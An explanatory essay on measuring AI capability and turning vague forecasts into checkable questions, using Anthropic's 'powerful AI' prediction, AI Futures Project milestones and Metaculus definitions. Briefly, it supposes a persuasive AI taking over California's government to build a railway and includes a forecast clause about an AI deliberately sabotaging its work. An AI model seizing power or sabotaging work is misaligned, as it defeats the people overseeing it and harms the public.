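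Different companies' losses are hard to compare even if everyone is honest. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The average loss also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If a document has a total loss of 1,000, a model that splits it into 1,000 tokens averages 1.0 per token, while an equally good model that splits it into 800 averages 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve that part of the problem.

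The other difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as a name the writer picked at random. A model that improves from 0.70 to 0.65 has eliminated half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only an eighth if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to represent larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, but nobody can say how large those leaps would be without knowing the floor.

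### Uneven ability

Every scale so far reduces ability to one number, but real systems' abilities are too uneven for that. For example, OpenAI's o3 recognised that some rocks were in Nepal but placed an ordinary house in the wrong state. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models already are.

Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in planning experiments, while system B scores 60 in both. A has the higher weighted average if mathematics counts for more than four-sevenths of the total, and B does if it counts for less. When each of two systems outscores the other on some ability, the choice of weights can put either one first, so the overall score depends partly on what its designer thought important.

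Averages are especially misleading when a project needs several abilities at once. Suppose a drug programme has five steps that must all succeed. A system with a 99% chance of success at four steps and 10% at the fifth averages 81%, but completes the programme less than 10% of the time. A system with a 70% chance at every step has a lower average but completes the programme 17% of the time. One weak ability can make a project fail even when the system is superhuman at everything else, unless people or other machines can do that step.

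By definition, a superintelligence would exceed human ability at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, but its lead could vary widely between them. It might outperform experts a millionfold in algebra and only narrowly in designing clinical trials. The narrow lead would matter more for a claim about ageing. A forecaster therefore does better to choose a scale for the specific task, and to use a general scale only for general trends.

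| Scale | If no human can do the task | Fit for | Not fit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg–Hutter score | Still defined, but nobody can compute it | Explaining what general intelligence beyond people could mean | Measuring any real system |
| Elo rating | Works if rules decide the winner | Games and other direct contests | Work without an opponent, or that voters can't judge |
| Combined test index | Works if someone can check the answers | Comparing models and their rate of progress | Multiples such as "twice as able" |
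| Time horizon | Fails, because there is no human time | Tasks that take people from seconds to about a day | Projects of months, and unsolved problems |
| Experts or years of work | Works only if people could have succeeded eventually | Claims about the pace of research | Feats that no number of people could manage |
| Perplexity | Works down to an unknown floor | Following one developer's pretraining over time | Comparing companies, or predicting particular abilities |

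## How to write a capability claim that can be checked

A scale can show how capable a system is, but a claim about what the system could do needs several other parts, and people usually leave most of them out. The table lists the nine parts of a precise claim and uses the example "AI can find new antibiotics" to show how two honest people could disagree about whether the claim came true if a part were missing.

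| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| System and computing budget | A company succeeds by running a million copies at a cost of $1 billion, but the sceptic thought the claim was about a chatbot |
| Outcome | The believer counts a molecule that kills bacteria in a dish, and the sceptic counts only a drug that cures patients |
| Comparator | The AI does better than a graduate student and worse than the best drug company |
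| Starting resources and permissions | The AI succeeds only because a company lets it read 50 years of private laboratory records |
| Time allowed | The drug arrives after 30 years |
| Success rate | One design in 10,000 works |
| Strength (possible, feasible or achieved) | The believer shows that chemistry allows such a drug, and the sceptic replies that nobody has made one |
| Conditions assumed | A war stops all clinical trials, and nobody knows whether the forecast failed |
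| Probability | The forecaster said that AI "could well" do it, which one listener took to mean 30% and another 80% |

Small changes in how an outcome is defined can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for machines able to take over every human occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first.

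Strength can also have more than three levels. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described how NASA replaced vague descriptions of a technology's quality with a series of readiness levels. Engineers can say whether a device has worked in a laboratory, worked in the field or flown on a mission. A medical claim could likewise specify whether a treatment works in cells, in mice, in a first patient or in general use.

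### The clairvoyance test

A question about the future is precise enough to check if a clairvoyant, who can see everything that will ever happen but can't read your mind, could answer it without asking what you meant. "Will AI transform medicine by 2040?" fails this test, because the clairvoyant would see every hospital in 2040 and still not know what you count as a transformation. A question that passes is "Will life expectancy at birth in Japan exceed 90 in 2040, according to the first figure its government publishes?"

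Questions that look concrete can also be too vague to check. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* includes "routinely and autonomously" proving theorems that today's top mathematics journals would publish, with the AI also choosing what to prove. A clairvoyant who had seen the autumn of 2026 would still have to ask how many theorems a year counts as "routinely", and whether the Navier–Stokes proof qualifies when people picked the problem and passed ideas between groups of agents.

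FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* advises naming the document or announcement that would prove the event happened. For example, you might ask whether the *Annals of Mathematics* will publish ten papers in 2029 that credit an AI with choosing and proving the main theorem. The clairvoyant could answer that, but the answer might be no only because the journal had banned such papers. A careful author would name a second source for that case.

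In 2026 a written threshold led to a dispute of this kind. Anthropic's policy sets early warning thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of internal data, so the dispute was probably partly about what the threshold's wording required.

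Even when a question passes the test, people can get it wrong by answering a different one. Tetlock recalls asking forecasters whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some read this as "Did Israel kill Arafat?", were sure that it hadn't, and answered no. Investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways. Similarly, someone who dislikes AI companies may read a question about a clinical trial as one about whether the companies are honest.

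### One master key or many keys

"For each task, some AI beats people" doesn't imply "one AI beats people at every task". People who infer the second claim from the first confuse the order of what logicians call quantifiers, here the words "each" and "some". Stockfish beats everyone at chess and KataGo beats almost everyone at Go, but neither can play the other's game.

Surveys often ask when machines as a group will be able to do something, which is a weaker claim than a single system being able to do it. *Forecasting AI Progress* asked researchers when machines would "collectively" be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. A large collection of specialised programs would satisfy that, so a reader who takes the answer as a date for a single superhuman mind has confused the two claims.

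The gap can sometimes be closed easily with a program that passes each task to the right specialist, so that the whole bundle counts as one system. The program works badly for jobs that need several abilities at once, such as noticing during a conversation that a patient's account doesn't match their scan. It also fails on tasks that have no specialist.

"A superintelligence could cure any disease within ten years" doesn't imply that it could cure all diseases within ten years, since the projects might compete for the same laboratories and volunteers. The writer should therefore specify whether the system must do everything at once.

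### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", the Nobel-level system in Amodei's forecasts for medicine, in late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt tried to make this checkable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. He inferred that powerful AI would be able to do three things:

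- carry out virtually all AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would
- do virtually all the research work that people could do remotely at a given company, in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though not necessarily all at once.

Greenblatt would count the prediction as clearly false if AI systems obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. This is a great improvement, but if AI could do the first and not the other two, the prediction would be neither clearly false nor clearly true. He thinks the first is the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

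Anthropic also hadn't given a probability. It wrote "we expect" in one place and "could emerge as soon as" in another, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%. His own figure was 6%. If you trusted both forecasts equally beforehand, you should favour Greenblatt's by nearly two to one if the prediction fails (0.94/0.50), and Anthropic's by about eight to one if it comes true (0.50/0.06).

To avoid waiting until 2027, he worked out what 2026 would look like if Anthropic were right.

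| Month of 2026 | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.8 times | A day's work |
| June | Almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September | About 5 times | Many months' work |
| December | AI replaces them | Virtually all |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the row for March. The evidence is now mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports a faster timetable than his. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the company's best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People tend to overestimate such gains, but Anthropic's models were also improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had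 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Other reported results are much weaker than those in the table. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The company and the kind of task are different, but this is much less than usually completing many months of work. At Anthropic, people still direct the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish summarising METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

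So 6% now looks too low, though the prediction will probably still fail. Something like 15 or 20% seems reasonable with less than seven months left. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt also raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly avoids the term "AGI" and defines a series of milestones.

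| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Ahead of the best person by twice as much as the best person is ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

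The project's technical definitions specify conditions that most capability claims omit. An Automated Coder may use 5% of the company's computing power. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and must then be able to do 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power.

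Several definitions are hard to check because they depend on choices nobody will make. A company won't have to choose between its AI and the best human researchers, so a clairvoyant who sees only what happens could not say which it would prefer. A better question might be whether most of its research managers say in an anonymous survey that they would keep the AI.

The definitions also become harder to apply above the human range. "Twice as much" is measured in standard deviations here. If the best person is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence would have to be nine above it. Only about one person in nine billion billion would be that able, so applying the definition means imagining a population far larger than Earth's.

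In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their median dates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. They also gave a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's assessment, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large at under 4%.

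These dates are very uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check it. The project's own estimates have also moved a lot. In December 2025 it pushed back its date for automated coding by three to five years after improving its model, and in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) it moved the date earlier again. Still, because the project publishes numbers, anyone can see how wrong its model was.

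The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose you give a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and put the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Your overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Two people who quote 60% and 45% may therefore hold the same view, with only the first assuming no slowdown. Mowshowitz puts the figure somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The post also lists some of the events people mean by "timelines", from the first AI with a given ability to human extinction.

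### Shared definitions

On the forecasting site Metaculus, thousands of people answer questions that have written rules. One question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* by casens (2021), asks how soon superintelligence will follow. It defines a superintelligent AI as one that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans, or can learn to do so within a week. The tasks include playing football and cooking, which the system may design robots to do.

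A system that outthinks 20,000 experts could fail this test because its robots play football badly, while one that only matches the best person at everything could pass, even though that wouldn't make it better than a large organisation. Anyone who uses a Metaculus date should check that Metaculus defines "superintelligence" the way they do.

Dates from different questions don't always fit together either. In October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and a median gap of 28 months between that and superintelligence, which together put superintelligence in January 2030. But the median for the first "general" AI, which only has to pass some exams and a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car, was November 2030. It makes no sense for superintelligence to come first. Nobody necessarily made a mistake, since different people answered each question and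 medians don't add up exactly, but the dates can't be treated as a single forecast.

The AI Forecasting Dictionary, launched in 2019, was meant to save people from inventing a new definition for every question. A forecaster tags a question with the dictionary's version number, so that later changes to a definition don't alter the question, and marks any word used in a different sense with ^. For example, the dictionary counts a job as "automatable" once a machine can outperform the median employee after no more than six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the cost.

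That definition is precise, but it may surprise people because it ignores cost. If an employee costs $60,000 a year, the job could count as "automatable" because of a machine that costs $600 million a year, even though no employer would buy it. The definition measures what is feasible, so it is a poor guide to who will lose their job.

### A railway from San Francisco to Los Angeles

The AI researcher Adrien Ecoffet asked whether a "superpersuasive" AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles in under ten years, for under $50 billion, using existing construction technology. California voters approved a bond for such a line in 2008, when officials expected it to cost about $33 billion. Later official estimates passed $100 billion.

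The question specifies the outcome, the budget, the time and the technology, which is more than most claims do, but not how persuasive the AI is or what it is allowed to do. Mowshowitz recounts that Dean Ball answered no, and added that reforming California's environmental law and channelling tens of billions of dollars through the state's government didn't seem realistic or worth prioritising. Another AI researcher, Nat McAleese, warned that anyone who finds the answer obvious is overconfident. Mowshowitz thinks a sufficiently persuasive AI could do it, but only by taking over at least the state government along the way.

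Ecoffet asked what an AI *could* do, but Ball's remark about priorities concerns what it *would* do. Mowshowitz's answer of yes also depends on something a benevolent system would presumably refuse to do. He and Ball could therefore agree on all the facts and still give opposite answers.

Two separate questions would be better. In the first, the AI may do anything that words can achieve. In the second, it may publish arguments, advise officials and negotiate with landowners, but may not lie, threaten anyone or hold power itself. Both should specify which year's dollars the budget is in, and count the railway as built when paying passengers can make the whole journey in under three hours. The second version is harder because, although persuasion may bring faster permits and fewer lawsuits, it doesn't make tunnels cheaper to dig.

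### Three claims rewritten

The vague claim about ageing is that a benevolent superintelligence could end it. A checkable version might be:

> Suppose that by the end of 2045 a panel of seven scientists chosen by the Royal Society certifies that an AI running on at most one gigawatt of power is a superintelligence. The AI may use all published research, the laboratories that exist on the day of certification and $1 trillion, but it may test treatments only on volunteers and with a regulator's approval. There is then a 50% probability that, within 15 years of certification, a randomised trial lasting at least two years, with at least 5,000 people aged 80 to 84 in each group, will report that people given a treatment the AI designed died at no more than a fifth of the rate of people given ordinary care. The forecast is void if no regulator allows such a trial, or if an official inquiry finds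 that the AI deliberately withheld or sabotaged its work.

The risk of death doubles about every eight years, so cutting it to a fifth would give people the risk of someone about 19 years younger. This is much less than ending ageing, but a trial could show it. A treatment that only slowed ageing would not satisfy the claim. The clause about sabotage replaces the assumption that the superintelligence is benevolent, since nobody can observe benevolence directly.

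A common claim about persuasion is that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. One stubborn person would disprove that. Here is a version that people could test with the AI they have:

> Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 adult smokers who say they don't intend to quit to talk to either an AI or a professional stop-smoking counsellor, with 1,000 in each group. The AI is a single model that was on public sale in 2028 and may use $100 of computing per person. Each smoker gets five hours of video calls over a month. Neither the AI nor the counsellors may say anything false or offer money. There is a 15% chance that, in the first such trial to publish results before 2032, at least twice as many smokers in the AI group as in the counsellor group will pass a breath test for smoking six months later. The forecast is void if nobody publishes such a trial by then.

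The outcome is something people do, whereas most persuasion experiments have measured opinions. The rules also allow only the kind of persuasion a benevolent system would use.

The third claim is that AI will make scientific discoveries beyond human scientists. This version puts the AI in a contest:

> Suppose that before 2031 a panel of biologists sets ten open questions about how cells work. One AI system tackles all ten, competing on each against a different team of 20 experienced biologists. For each question, each side gets two years, $20 million for experiments, and technicians who follow instructions but suggest nothing. The AI may also use $50 million of computing, and the biologists may use any software released before 2021. Other laboratories repeat the experiments, and the panel then picks the better answer without knowing whose it is. There is a 75% probability that the AI will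 win on at least seven of the ten questions. The forecast is void if nobody holds such a contest.

The rule about technicians defines "autonomously", and using one system for all ten questions avoids the quantifier error. The three probabilities are rough judgements. Anyone who disagrees with them can substitute their own without changing the questions, and the two forecasters can later see whose were closer.

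### Claims that nobody can settle soon

The claim about ageing may not resolve until 2060. It is a conditional forecast because it applies only if a superintelligence exists. The condition lets people who disagree about when AI will arrive compare their views of what it could do. Metaculus has a set of questions about the world five years after AGI. In October 2026, its forecasters gave a 4.5% chance that mind uploading would have happened by five years after AGI, and put annual growth in the world economy at 7.4%, more than double its recent rate. Only 85 people had answered the first question and 35 the second.

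A conditional forecast has two drawbacks. If the condition is never met, the forecast can't be checked. The condition can also include other assumptions, because a world that builds a superintelligence by 2030 probably differs in other ways from one that takes until 2045. The earlier world may have better laboratory robots or laxer regulators.

Early indicators give some evidence before the main claim can be checked. A good indicator is much more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it's false. Suppose you give the ageing claim a 50% chance, and you think a drug that extends the remaining life of old mice by half has a 40% chance of appearing by 2032 if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it's false. If the drug appears by then, the odds on the claim rise fourfold, and your probability goes from 50% to 80%. If it doesn't, your probability falls to 40%. It's best to write these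 numbers down in advance, because it's tempting to dismiss the indicator as irrelevant once you know the result.

Many popular indicators are much weaker than this. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt objects that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how useful it is. When AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, employees reported that it sped them up by only 20–40%.

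Indicators can also become less useful over time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers to METR's time horizons, partly because nobody could say what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A forecaster planning for 2060 should choose several indicators and expect some to stop being useful.

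You can also break a distant claim into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose you give a superintelligence by 2045 a 70% chance. If it arrives, you give it a 60% chance of developing a treatment that works. If the treatment works, you think there is an 80% chance that regulators approve it, and if they do, a 90% chance that a million people receive it by 2070. Multiplying these gives about 30%. Each figure after the first has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, which often makes it higher than it would otherwise be. For example, regulators are more likely to approve a treatment that works very well.

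Treating connected steps in a forecast as independent can make their combined probability much too low. In 17% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI improved at least as explosively after automating research as in the group's earlier "AI 2027" model. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, the figure was 35%, because some of the same assumptions speed up both the coder's arrival and the later improvement. If you gave such a coder a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, the correct probability for both steps would be 10% of 35%, or 3.5%. Using the overall 17% instead would give 1.7%.

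### What a precise question can miss

A question that anyone can check may still miss what people wanted to know. Metaculus's question about weakly general AI was still open in October 2026, weeks after AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. One of its criteria is that the system learn to explore a 1984 video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, from less than 100 hours of play. This was a reasonable sign of general ability when the question was written, but few people would now choose it over proving a famous theorem.

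A question can also be settled for the wrong reason. The AI Forecasting Dictionary gives the example of asking whether a government would nationalise an AI laboratory by 2024. The answer might have been yes if the United States had rescued General Motors in a financial crisis, because the carmaker does research on self-driving cars. The dictionary also warns about questions that depend on an obscure contest, such as one for programs that play *Angry Birds*, because if nobody enters, the result shows only a lack of interest.

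Passing a test may also show less than it seems to. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes a question about whether interviewers could tell an AI from a human scientist, and remarks that an AI could pass without being able to replace people, who do much more than answer questions. Similarly, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks used in forecasts overstate how well AI copes with the messy work inside real companies, because benchmark tasks have to be tidy enough for a computer to mark.

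An author can avoid some of this by appointing a judge. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a small prediction market that will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. It stood at 76%, so its few traders mostly expected a system that doesn't deserve to be called AGI to meet the Metaculus criteria. The question passes the clairvoyance test, since a clairvoyant could foresee the creator's verdict, but everyone else has to forecast both what AI will do and how one person will feel about it.

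It often works better to bracket a vague question with two precise ones. For example, you might want to know whether medicine will have brought ageing under control by 2070. One precise question could be about an event that would be more than enough for a yes, such as a million treated people over 80 dying at the rate of 30-year-olds. The other could be about an event that is necessary for a yes, such as regulators approving a drug for slowing ageing. If you give the first event a 15% chance and the second 70%, your probability for the vague claim must lie between the two. When the gap is that wide, much of the uncertainty may come from the words "under control", and a third question between the two would narrow the gap.
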